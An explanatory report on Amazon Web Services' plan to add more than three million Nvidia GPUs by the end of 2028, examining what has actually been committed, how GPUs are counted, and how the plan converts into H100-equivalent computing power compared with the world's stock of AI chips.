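# Amazon Web Services' plan to add more than three million Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2028

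## Background: AWS, Nvidia and how a cloud company adds AI capacity

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud-computing division. It runs large buildings full of computers, called data centers, and rents the use of those computers to other organizations over the internet. In two announcements in 2026, Amazon set out plans for AWS to add more than three million graphics processing units (GPUs) by the end of 2028. GPUs are the chips that do most of the world's AI computing, and these will come from Nvidia, which dominates the market. To earn money from the chips, AWS also needs buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them, and customers who want to use them.

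### What AWS sells, and to whom

AWS's basic product is computing time. Through a service called Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), a customer picks a type of server, runs software on it remotely and hands it back when the work ends. AWS calls each rented server an "instance". It also sells storage, databases, data analysis and ready-made AI tools. Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists start-ups, government agencies and academic institutions among AWS's customers.

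AWS's first customers were start-ups. Amazon has told its shareholders how Dropbox, Pinterest and Slack built their businesses on AWS while pundits doubted that large enterprises or governments would use it. Netflix decided in 2008 to move all its applications to AWS, and General Electric and the CIA became customers later. The agreements that Amazon (2026) listed with its third-quarter results include ones with NATO, Verizon and Nvidia, which also supplies AWS. AWS's sales in that quarter were $46.0 billion, a little under 25% of Amazon's total.

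AWS customers can pay in several ways, and the differences matter when judging a plan to buy millions of chips. *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* describes the most flexible option, which is billed by the hour or the second, with a one-minute minimum and no long-term commitment. With on-demand rental, AWS bears the whole risk that a machine sits idle. Under a Savings Plan, AWS charges less to customers who commit to spending a set amount per hour for one or three years. Customers can also use a Capacity Block to reserve GPUs for particular dates and pay up front.

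In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, a recent generation, at $112.32 an hour in Oregon, or $14.04 per GPU. Booking the server for a week at that rate would cost about $18,870.

The largest customers negotiate their own contracts. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told Platformer in *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* that customers often commit to three or five years of use. AWS's backlog is the part of these contracts it has yet to deliver. A long contract moves some of the risk from AWS to the customer, but only to the extent that the customer can pay.

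### Why AI work runs on GPUs

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is, mechanically, a very long list of numbers, which engineers call parameters. To produce a piece of text, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds up the products and passes the results on to another round of the same. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses all of them, each fragment of a word in its answer takes roughly two trillion arithmetic operations. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which cuts the work a good deal.)

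Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a machine can do huge numbers of them at once. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is poorly suited to this because it has a modest number of powerful cores, designed to get through long chains of different steps quickly. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that all perform the same operation on different numbers. Engineers originally designed GPUs to draw video-game graphics, which similarly require running the same calculation for every pixel on the screen.

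Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known chips for AI computing, but they have competitors. The general term for chips built for this work is AI accelerator, which covers both Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's own Trainium line. A company's reported count of installed "AI chips" may include both.

One GPU is rarely enough because large models don't fit in its memory. The eight GPUs in the server priced above have 2.1 terabytes of fast memory between them, or about 0.26 terabytes each, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, so it needs at least four of those GPUs, not counting memory for the work in progress. Once engineers split a model across several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange results constantly, and slow wiring between them can waste much of their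 speed.

A rack-scale system is a cabinet of GPUs wired to work as one machine. Nvidia sells one that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a liquid-cooled cabinet, and describes the GPUs as acting like "a single, massive GPU". The "72" in product names such as NVL72 is the number of GPUs. AWS rents out a full system for about $762 an hour. It had to change its cooling to accommodate these systems. CRN's *AWS Unleashes New Nvidia Blackwell-Based Servers For Advanced AI Tasks* reported that they were the first liquid-cooled hardware AWS had deployed at scale.

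AI developers use GPUs to train models and to run them. During training, which often takes weeks, thousands of GPUs work together to process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's parameters. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does much of its training on AWS. Other companies send requests to finished models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service.

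Training and inference require different things of a data-center operator. A large training run needs a great many GPUs close together, but their location matters less. For inference, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argued in a 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders that customers want the computing near their existing applications and data so that answers come back faster. Nvidia, in *GTC26 San Jose Highlights* (2026), goes further and declares that inference has replaced training as what defines AI. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that view, since inference needs chips for as long as people use a model. Still, the underlying point seems sound, because demand for a popular model's answers continues after its training run ends.

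### The companies' spokespeople

Four people make most of the public claims about the plan, and all of them have a stake in its success.

Andy Jassy ran AWS from 2006, first as a senior vice president and then as its chief executive. He became chief executive of Amazon in July 2021 and answers to shareholders for its spending. Matt Garman joined Amazon as a business-school intern in 2005, before AWS had launched, and became one of the first product managers for EC2. He later ran EC2, then AWS's sales and marketing, and has led AWS since June 2024.

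Matt Wood is AWS's chief AI and technology officer. He worked on AI and machine learning at AWS for more than 14 years, left in 2024 for the professional services firm PwC, and returned in 2026. He reports to AWS's chief marketing officer, despite his technical title, and spends much of the job with customers, according to GeekWire's *AWS veteran Matt Wood returns to cloud giant in new role*. The role gives him a good view of what customers want but makes it harder for him to describe it with detachment.

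Nvidia is a Californian company that Jensen Huang, its chief executive, founded in 1993. It began with graphics chips for games and still makes them, but most of its revenue now comes from data centers, which brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia and AWS have worked together on GPUs in the cloud for 16 years.

### From a purchase plan to usable capacity

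If AWS decides to add another 100,000 GPUs, six things have to happen before they bring in any money, several of them at the same time.

AWS and Nvidia agree in a contract on how many GPUs AWS will get, of which generation, and when. Such a contract can be less binding than it sounds. In its report for 2025, Amazon described its purchase obligations and open orders, including those for capital equipment, as "generally cancellable in full or in part". That description predates both of the 2026 GPU announcements, so it doesn't establish the terms AWS agreed with Nvidia, but it shows Amazon's usual practice.

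Nvidia designs its chips and has other firms make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. Other companies supply the memory and assemble the racks. AWS competes with every other large buyer for the output, and Amazon warns investors that it relies on a limited group of suppliers for GPUs.

To house more GPUs, AWS needs either land and a building with the right cooling, or a suitable building to lease. At the end of 2025, it leased about as much floor space as it owned. Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex. Amazon's company-wide capex also includes robots and satellites, so the total is not the price of the GPUs alone.

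A utility has to agree to connect a data center to the grid and supply it, and may have to build new lines or a substation first. The power capacity of large data centers is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the average demand of 800,000 American homes. AWS added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 for computing of every kind, according to Jassy's letter. Amazon also signs contracts to buy electricity, some for as long as 20 years.

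During installation, technicians bring in the racks, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and test them. This is quick compared with putting up a building. Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

The last step is the sale, when AWS offers the machines to customers, or assigns them to one that has already signed up, and starts billing. AWS has the least control over this step. On the same October call, Jassy said customers were taking the new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. If that continues, the sale adds little delay.

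These steps have very different lead times. Garman told Platformer that AWS often invests in land, data centers and power three to five years ahead, but commits to server parts, chips and memory perhaps three to six months ahead, when it has a fairly good idea of demand. Jassy wrote in his letter that AWS typically pays for components 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. The two accounts are compatible because Garman was describing when planning starts, while Jassy was describing when AWS spends the cash.

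AWS announced the second and larger batch of GPUs in August 2026, 28 months before the end of 2028. If land and power take three years or more to secure, as Garman's figures suggest, AWS must have begun securing much of what it needs well before the announcement. Otherwise it will have to find faster options, such as leasing buildings that already have power.

A delay at any step delays the whole, because the capacity is ready only when the slowest part is. As a rough formula:

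date of usable capacity = latest of (chips delivered, building finished, power connected) + installation time

In a hypothetical project, the chips arrive on March 1, the building is finished on May 1, the utility connects the power on September 1, and installation takes a month, so customers can start work on October 1. Getting the chips three months earlier would not change that date, because installation has to wait for power, but getting the power three months earlier would move it to July 1. Nvidia makes the same point in general terms in its *2026 Annual Report*, which says that land, power, cooling, networking and systems "must scale in parallel".

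Waiting is expensive, too. At the August 2026 list price of $14.04 an hour, 10,000 idle Blackwell Ultra GPUs would mean about $3.4 million in lost rent a day, or $101 million over 30 days. The real loss would be smaller, because customers on long contracts generally pay less than list price and no operator keeps every chip busy around the clock. But the idle time would use up part of the chips' short working life, which Jassy's letter puts at five to six years for chips and servers, compared with 30 or more for a data center.

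This partly explains why AWS secures sites and electricity years ahead, on a fairly uncertain forecast, but leaves its firm commitments on chips until late. Garman argues that land and power hold their value, so if AWS buys too much of either, it can sell the surplus, perhaps at a modest loss. GPUs are riskier to buy early because newer generations keep arriving to compete with them.

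## What AWS has committed to, and what it has not

AWS has announced two batches of Nvidia GPUs, one of more than a million and one of two million, which news reports add together to get "more than three million". Adding them is reasonable, although the batches overlap in time. The companies have revealed much less about what AWS must buy than the headlines suggest.

### Where the figure comes from

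AWS (2026) gave the first number at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, announcing that "starting in 2026" it would add more than a million Nvidia GPUs to its data centers around the world, including Blackwell and Rubin chips. It gave no end date. That week, Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale (very large data centers) and high-performance computing, told Reuters that Nvidia's sales of the GPUs to AWS would begin in 2026 and extend through 2027 (Nellis, 2026). Buck's dates are for sales, so a GPU sold in December 2027 might not be in use at AWS until 2028.

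On August 26, Amazon announced that AWS would deploy two million more in 2027 and 2028, because demand had exceeded the expectations behind the March plan. These GPUs are to come from the Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra generations, in order of release. Amazon mentioned the March plan first and then called the two million "additional", so the natural reading is that the batches add up:

more than 1 million + 2 million = more than 3 million

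The words "more than" come only from the March figure. *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees* (Amir, 2026), published in TechRadar on September 21, gave the total in its headline, with "before 2029" as the deadline.

On December 1, at AWS's annual re:Invent conference, Garman said he planned to deploy "2 million more over the next two years", according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). Taken literally, this doesn't quite match the August plan. If the second batch of two million GPUs is in addition to the March million, AWS still had to install all of the second batch that day, plus whatever remained of the first. For example, if it had already installed 600,000 GPUs, 2.4 million were still to come, and treating Garman's two million as everything outstanding would give a total of only 2.6 million for the whole plan. Garman was probably just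 repeating the August number, so Amazon's fuller wording in August is the better guide.

Nvidia and Amazon give different dates for the second batch. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held the same day as Amazon's announcement, chief financial officer Colette Kress said AWS was deploying the two million GPUs from "this quarter" through the second quarter of fiscal 2029. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so that means roughly August 2026 to July 2028. Amazon's period is also two years long but starts and ends five months later.

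Most likely, Nvidia meant GPUs shipped and Amazon meant GPUs in operation, although Kress did use the word "deploying". The size of the gap roughly fits that explanation, since Nvidia began production shipments of its Rubin systems in August and Garman announced the first ones for rent on December 1.

Neither company has published a yearly schedule. The table below gives a rough idea of what one might look like if the GPUs in each batch arrive at a steady rate. It assumes that the first batch is exactly one million GPUs, delivered from April 2026 to December 2027, and that the second is delivered over either Amazon's period or Nvidia's.

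| Year | GPUs added, using Amazon's dates for the second batch | GPUs added, using Nvidia's dates for the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.43 million | 0.85 million |
| 2027 | 1.57 million | 1.57 million |
| 2028 | 1.00 million | 0.58 million |

On both sets of dates, slightly more than half of the GPUs arrive in 2027, when the batches overlap. But the figure for 2026 is nearly twice as high on one set as on the other, so anyone judging whether AWS is on schedule first has to decide whose dates to use. The real deliveries won't be evenly spread. Kress expected growth in Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies to pick up again from the quarter ending in January 2027, as the supply of Rubin systems increased. That would make early deliveries lower than the table shows and later ones higher.

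### "Plans to deploy" and "buy"

In the key points at the top of its August announcement, Amazon writes that AWS "will deploy" the GPUs. In the body, it writes that the companies "plan to deploy" them, and further down it refers to "new commitments". AWS wrote in March that it "will add" a million GPUs, but by August Amazon was describing "plans to add" them. These differences may not mean much, since different people may have written the different parts. But Garman also used "plan" in December, and it is the safest word for what AWS has said in public.

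Reporters often chose stronger wording. TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs* also carried the headline "Amazon is buying 2 million Nvidia GPUs". Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order* uses the word "order" in its title, but the article itself says AWS expects to deploy the GPUs.

There is decent evidence that AWS agreed to buy the March batch. Nellis reported that the two companies had described a deal for AWS to buy the million GPUs, and an Nvidia executive discussed when the sales would take place. The evidence for the August batch is less direct. Kress told investors that Nvidia had purchase orders for Vera Rubin, its system combining Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs, from "every major hyperscaler", meaning the few companies, including AWS, that run data centers on the largest scale. So AWS had almost certainly ordered some Rubin GPUs by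 August 2026, but Kress didn't say how many.

Kress also disclosed that Nvidia had given longer payment terms to certain customers with strong credit ratings, for large purchases that it would ship over several quarters. Nvidia did not name the customers, and Amazon is one of several companies that would fit the description.

"Deploy" is also looser than "buy" because it doesn't specify who owns the GPUs. AWS could install machines leased from a finance company, for example, and still count them towards the plan.

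Announcing a plan does not legally oblige AWS to carry it out. Companies usually protect themselves further by labeling such announcements as forward-looking statements. Nvidia opened its August call with a standard warning that its expectations were subject to significant risks, that actual results "may differ materially", and that it accepted no duty to update its statements unless the law required it. Under US securities law, a proper warning gives a company considerable protection if a forecast fails and shareholders sue.

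If AWS had installed only two million GPUs by the end of 2028, nobody could demand the rest based on the announcements alone. Nvidia might have a claim under its contracts with AWS, depending on the minimum quantities, the delivery dates and the cost of canceling. The companies have not published any of these terms or a price.

### What the companies' accounts disclose

Amazon had committed to $439.7 billion in future payments as of December 31, 2025, according to a table in its annual report, which edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* reproduces. About three-quarters of that was debt, leases and similar financing. The most relevant line for chips is the $84.8 billion in "unconditional purchase obligations", which are purchases Amazon can't freely cancel. It covers property and equipment, but also energy, software, films and other digital media, and Amazon doesn't break it down by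 supplier.

The table leaves out open orders, which Amazon can generally cancel and which seem to matter a great deal. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it planned $200 billion of capital spending that year, but only $19.9 billion of its unconditional purchase obligations fell due in 2026. Even if all of that was for equipment, it would have covered only about a tenth of the planned spending. Some of the rest may have been for buildings that Amazon would pay for as work progressed, but much of it must have been for equipment that Amazon could still cancel or had not yet ordered. That fits Garman's account of committing to chips only a few months ahead.

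The table predates both GPU announcements, but the next one will give readers a way to check their terms. It will probably appear around February 2027, since Amazon filed its last annual report in early February. When an agreement has variable terms, Amazon counts only the part it can't avoid, such as a minimum quantity or a termination penalty, so any minimum number of GPUs that AWS has promised to take should appear in this line. At the end of 2025, the line included $8.9 billion for 2027 and $7.2 billion for 2028. An increase of tens of billions of dollars in those two years would suggest that AWS had made a good part of the plan binding, although new electricity contracts could also raise the figure. If the amounts hardly changed, most of the GPUs would probably still be orders that AWS could cancel.

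Amazon also reported in the same note that no vendor accounted for 10% or more of its purchases in 2025. Those purchases presumably include the goods that Amazon resells in its shops, so Nvidia could have sold it a very large number of chips and stayed below the threshold.

Nvidia's accounts contain larger numbers, but these are payments Nvidia has promised its suppliers, not orders from customers. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* puts its commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity at $279 billion in August 2026. With those commitments, Nvidia needs AWS and its other customers to keep buying.

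Nvidia could easily find another buyer at the moment for GPUs that AWS gave up. Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's growth rate would double in its next fiscal year, but that a supply shortage would hold growth to about 70%. Nvidia expected the shortage to last at least until that fiscal year ends in January 2028. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy told investors in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027.

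If the companies' forecasts are right, AWS has little use for its right to cancel for now, since giving up GPUs would mean turning customers away. The right becomes more useful in 2028, when supply may have caught up with demand and AWS, on Amazon's dates, would still have many of the GPUs to install, so the last year of the plan is the least certain. The forecasts are not neutral evidence, because both companies benefit when investors believe that demand exceeds supply.

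### What counts towards the two million

The August agreement covers more than GPUs. AWS will offer Nvidia's Vera CPUs, some attached to Rubin GPUs and others on their own. The companies will work together on networking and on NVLink Fusion, a technology for connecting Amazon's Trainium chips to one another and to Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's Nemotron models will be available through Amazon Bedrock, and Amazon's warehouse robots will use Nvidia's robotics software.

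The March deal was similarly broad. Buck told Reuters that, besides the million GPUs, it included Nvidia's Spectrum networking chips and its Groq chips, which specialize in inference. The networking chips were a significant change for AWS, which had spent years perfecting its own network equipment. Buck said AWS would keep using that equipment and install Nvidia's for certain large AI customers. CPUs, networking chips and Groq chips are not GPUs, so none of them should count towards the three million.

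Two groups of GPUs are harder to place. The first is the 100,000 that AWS and Nvidia plan to install for classified US government work. Amazon wrote that the two million would go across its global infrastructure, "including AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centers devoted to AI. It used the same term for the government sites, which hints that the 100,000 are part of the two million, but it also listed them separately and never stated how the two figures relate. Digital Citizen's *Amazon Expands AWS NVIDIA GPU Commitment to 3 Million Units* includes them in the three million as if this were settled. If they were extra, the total would rise by only about 3%, from 3 million to 3.1 million.

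The other group is Nvidia's RTX PRO line, which has smaller GPUs for jobs such as video streaming, graphics, data analysis and lighter AI work. In the same March post that announced the million GPUs, AWS said it would soon rent out servers with the RTX PRO 4500, a Blackwell GPU. AWS described the million as "including" Blackwell and Rubin chips, so on a plain reading the RTX PRO 4500 would count toward the total.

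The case for counting RTX PROs is weaker for the August batch, because Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra are generations of large data-center chips, and the RTX PRO 4500 isn't one of them. But Amazon wrote only of "NVIDIA GPUs" in its own account, and neither company has ruled out the smaller models. This uncertainty matters more than the one about government GPUs because nobody outside the companies knows how many RTX PROs AWS intends to buy. If they made up a tenth of the total, 300,000 of the three million GPUs would be much less powerful than the rest.

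### The $220 billion and the existing fleet

The $220 billion often mentioned in reports on the plan is Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026 across all its businesses, not the price of the GPUs. Jassy raised the estimate from $200 billion on July 30, four weeks before the August announcement, and Fortune reported that the reason was the higher cost of memory. At the end of October, D'Innocenzio reported, Jassy still expected Amazon to spend $220 billion. The 2026 estimate was therefore the same after AWS announced two million more GPUs, as one would expect if AWS will pay for most of them in later years.

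Another error concerns AWS's current GPUs, which Amir's headline describes as "thousands of existing H100, H200", two older Nvidia models. "Thousands" is probably far too low even for those two models, and it gives a misleading idea of the whole fleet. Garman said in December that AWS had already built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs. He gave no number and has an obvious reason to make the claim, but Kress had independently called AWS's stock of Nvidia equipment "vast".

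Amazon's deployment figures support them. Converge Digest, covering Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2026, reported that the company had deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the past year, more than half of them Trainium. The rest, presumably mostly Nvidia GPUs, could have numbered up to about a million. Even if Trainium made up 80% of the total, Amazon would have deployed about 420,000 other chips that year.

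The fleet that Garman described in December already included whatever AWS had installed from the March batch, so adding three million to it would count those GPUs twice. Jassy expects chips to last only five or six years, so AWS will also retire some of its older GPUs by the end of 2028, and the fleet will probably grow by fewer GPUs than AWS adds.

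## Converting three million GPUs into computing power

The computing power AWS gets from three million GPUs will depend heavily on which generations it installs. One Rubin Ultra GPU should do about seven times as much arithmetic per second as one Blackwell Ultra GPU. Estimating the range requires establishing what Nvidia counts as one GPU and then converting each generation into a common unit.

### What Nvidia counts as one GPU

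A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Chipmaking machines can't print a die much larger than 800 square millimeters, so Nvidia builds bigger GPUs by placing multiple dies side by side in one package. The H100, its leading GPU of 2023, has one die. Blackwell Ultra has two, which Nvidia joins with a very fast link so that software can treat them as one GPU. Rubin also has two. Rubin Ultra will have four, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*.

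Nvidia has switched between counting packages and counting dies as GPUs. It named its Blackwell cabinet NVL72 after the 72 packages inside. In March 2025, it announced that the number would refer to dies from Rubin onward, so roadmap coverage such as Wccftech's called the next cabinet "NVL144", although it also had 72 packages. By January 2026, Nvidia had gone back to counting packages, and it launched the same cabinet as the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia's current specifications list 72 Rubin GPUs in the cabinet.

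The same problem affects sales figures. In October 2025, Huang put the number of Blackwell GPUs shipped at six million, counting each package as two GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI chip industry, counts the same shipments as three million.

AWS is almost certainly counting packages rather than dies in its figure of three million GPUs. Each GPU in its Blackwell Ultra servers has about 0.26 terabytes of memory, which is roughly what a whole package holds and twice what a single die would have. If AWS had counted dies, the plan would amount to 1.5 million packages at most.

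Dividing by 72 gives a rough number of cabinets:

3,000,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 41,700 NVL72 systems

The real number of cabinets will be different, partly because AWS also installs Blackwell Ultra and Rubin GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* reported that Rubin Ultra will also go into a larger cabinet called Kyber, which holds 144 packages. If a million of the GPUs were Rubin Ultras in Kyber cabinets and the rest were in NVL72s, AWS would need about 34,700 cabinets. Under the current naming rule, a Kyber cabinet would be an "NVL144", but the 2025 roadmap used that name for a cabinet with half as many packages, so its meaning depends on the date of the source.

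### Comparing the generations

A GPU's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply and move. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A fair comparison has to use the same format for every chip, so the table below uses 8-bit numbers, which all four GPUs can handle. One petaflop is a million billion operations per second.

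| GPU | Dies per package | Dense 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1.98 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2 | 5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 2 | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra | 4 | about 35 (estimate) | 1,024 GB | 32 TB/s |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a GPU can read data from its own memory. "Dense" means the GPU carries out every multiplication. Chipmakers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which a GPU can reach only when it can skip some of the work because many of the numbers are zeros. That isn't always possible in practice.

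Mixing sparse and dense figures produces misleadingly high ratios. When Nvidia launched Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported that it offered 50 petaflops for inference with 4-bit numbers, five times as much as the first Blackwell systems, and 35 petaflops for training, 3.5 times as much. Both ratios imply the same Blackwell speed of 10 petaflops. But Nvidia's current specifications list the 50 as sparse and the 35 as dense, so 3.5 is the like-for-like ratio.

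The H100 row is for the main data-center version. Some comparisons, including one by Dataku, list the H100 at 1.51 petaflops, which is the speed of a slower plug-in version. Using that figure would overstate every newer GPU's speed relative to the H100 by about 30%.

The Rubin Ultra row is the least certain, since Nvidia doesn't plan to release the chip until the second half of 2027. heise online expects it to have roughly double Rubin's computing power, so the table doubles Rubin's 8-bit speed. The memory figures come from 3DTested's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* and could easily change. Rubin's own bandwidth figure went from 13 TB/s on the 2025 roadmap to 22 TB/s at its launch in January 2026, and is now 19.2 TB/s.

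### From GPUs to H100-equivalents

The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. For a mixture of generations, the results add up:

H100-equivalents = sum over generations of (number of GPUs × speed relative to an H100)

A Blackwell Ultra GPU has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s (5 ÷ 1.98), a Rubin about 8.8, and a Rubin Ultra about 17.7. If all three million GPUs were Blackwell Ultras, AWS would add 7.6 million H100-equivalents, and if they were all Rubin Ultras, it would add 53 million. The actual total will fall between these figures because Amazon has named all three generations, but they differ sevenfold, so the computing power added depends heavily on the mix.

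The two mixes below are more realistic. The late-weighted mix assumes that GPUs arrive at a steady rate on Amazon's dates, with only Blackwell Ultras in 2026, only Rubins in 2027 and only Rubin Ultras in 2028. In the early-weighted mix, half the GPUs are Blackwell Ultras, and Rubin Ultras arrive so late or so slowly that AWS gets only 300,000 by the end of 2028.

| Generation | GPUs, early-weighted | H100-equivalents | GPUs, late-weighted | H100-equivalents |
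|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 1.5 million | 3.8 million | 0.4 million | 1.0 million |
| Rubin | 1.2 million | 10.6 million | 1.6 million | 14.1 million |
| Rubin Ultra | 0.3 million | 5.3 million | 1.0 million | 17.7 million |
| Total | 3.0 million | 19.7 million | 3.0 million | 32.8 million |

The late-weighted mix has two-thirds more computing power than the early-weighted one, for the same number of GPUs. It is probably too optimistic, since new generations tend to start slowly and overlap with the old ones. Nvidia expected Rubin systems to bring in only about a fifth of its data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Global News, so most of the GPUs AWS received that year were probably Blackwells of one kind or another. (The March batch may include ordinary Blackwells as well as Blackwell Ultras. That makes little difference here, because their 8-bit speeds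 are about the same.)

Rubin Ultra matters most to the result. In the late-weighted mix, it makes up a third of the GPUs and more than half of the computing power. If Nvidia delayed it past 2028 and AWS took a million more Rubins instead, AWS would still meet its published target of three million GPUs, but the total computing power would fall from 32.8 million H100-equivalents to 24.0 million.

### The plan against the world's stock of AI chips

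By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. That number follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimated that Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total. The number of physical chips sold was also about 20 million, because many were weaker than an H100, many were stronger, and the differences happened to cancel out.

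Even with the early-weighted mix, AWS would add about as much computing power as the whole world had bought up to 2025.

The plan would add between 8 and 13 times the computing power Amazon had. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the total, which made it the third-largest owner behind Google and Microsoft.

These estimates are slightly at odds with Garman's claim in December 2026 that AWS had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs. At the end of 2025, Microsoft owned nearly 3.5 million H100-equivalents, mostly from Nvidia, which was more than Amazon owned from all suppliers. AWS may have overtaken Microsoft during 2026, or Garman may have been counting GPUs of every age and size, in which case AWS could have the most Nvidia GPUs without having the most Nvidia computing power.

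The comparison with the world's stock will be quite different by the end of 2028. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, an order equal to 10% of one quarter's sales would equal 5% of quarterly sales nine months later and 2.5% after 18 months.

Projecting the trend forward takes one more number. Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the main chip companies, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. The whole market was therefore about 4.5 million that quarter. If sales double every nine months, they grow by 26% a quarter, and adding up the quarters gives the following:

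| End of year | World total sold (million H100-equivalents) | Whole AWS plan as a share, early-weighted | Whole AWS plan as a share, late-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 99% | 164% |
| 2026 | 53 | 37% | 62% |
| 2027 | 137 | 14% | 24% |
| 2028 | 349 | 6% | 9% |

Each row compares the complete plan with the world total at that date, although AWS won't finish installing it until the end of 2028. The plan matches or exceeds everything sold up to 2025, but it would make up only 6% to 9% of the world total by the time AWS finishes it.

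TPU figures give some support to the first year of this projection. Google's TPU chips accounted for 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. Nine months later, shipments of TPUs by Broadcom, which helps Google make them, had reached 2 million, about double the earlier figure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The later years are much less certain. Epoch AI saw some signs of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant, and it thought they might only reflect a lull between Nvidia's chip generations. If sales doubled every twelve months instead of every nine, the world total at the end of 2028 would be about 219 million, and AWS's plan would make up 9% to 15% of it.

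A lower forecast, published by the New York Times in July 2026 and quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, had the world on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. The newspaper started from 20 million chips in July 2026 and doubled that every nine months. But Epoch AI's figure of 20 million is for late 2025. Doubling at the same rate from then gives 320 million, close to the 349 million in the table.

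If the nine-month trend held, the Nvidia plan would not be enough to maintain Amazon's share of the world's AI computing power. Keeping an eighth of 349 million H100-equivalents would take about 44 million. Amazon had 2.5 million and the plan adds 20 to 33 million, so Trainium and any other chips would have to supply the remaining 8 to 21 million. The plan looks like a large part of what AWS needs to keep up with its rivals, rather than an attempt to pull ahead of them.

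### Why useful work differs from speed on paper

All of these conversions use the speeds on Nvidia's specification sheets, which are the most a GPU could do if it never had to wait for anything. Real GPUs wait a great deal, for data from their own memory and for results from other GPUs. The claims that AWS and Nvidia made on December 1, 2026, when Rubin systems became available on AWS, show how much the answer depends on the measurement. All of them compare Rubin with GB300, the rack-scale system built on Blackwell Ultra:

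- Garman claimed nearly twice the training performance and 2.5 times the inference performance, in the keynote that Haranas covered.
- Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, claimed 2.3 times the "GPU compute".
- Buck also reported a tenfold increase on Amazon Ergo, a new AI model from AWS, in Nvidia's own initial tests.

The 2.3 ratio almost certainly comes from dividing the speeds on the specification sheets. Rubin's dense speed with 4-bit numbers is 35 petaflops and Blackwell Ultra's is 15, and 35 ÷ 15 is 2.33. Buck also gave a ratio of 2.6 for the eight-GPU servers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the Blackwell Ultra GPU in those servers at 13.5 petaflops, and 35 ÷ 13.5 is 2.59. With 8-bit numbers, the format used to calculate H100-equivalents, the ratio for the rack-scale systems would be 3.5, because Blackwell Ultra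 gains more speed than Rubin from switching to 4 bits.

Garman's training figure is lower than any of these ratios. He didn't say which models AWS had tested or in what format, but a shortfall is normal because GPUs in a large training run spend part of their time exchanging results, which faster arithmetic doesn't speed up. If "nearly two" is typical, H100-equivalents overstate the gain from replacing Blackwell Ultra with Rubin.

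Memory bandwidth often limits the speed of inference. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the parameters it uses from memory. Suppose those parameters take up 100 gigabytes on a single GPU. A Blackwell Ultra, at 8 terabytes per second, can read them 80 times a second, so one user gets at most about 80 tokens a second. A Rubin can read them 192 times a second. That is 2.4 times as fast, a ratio that depends only on memory bandwidth and is close to Garman's 2.5.

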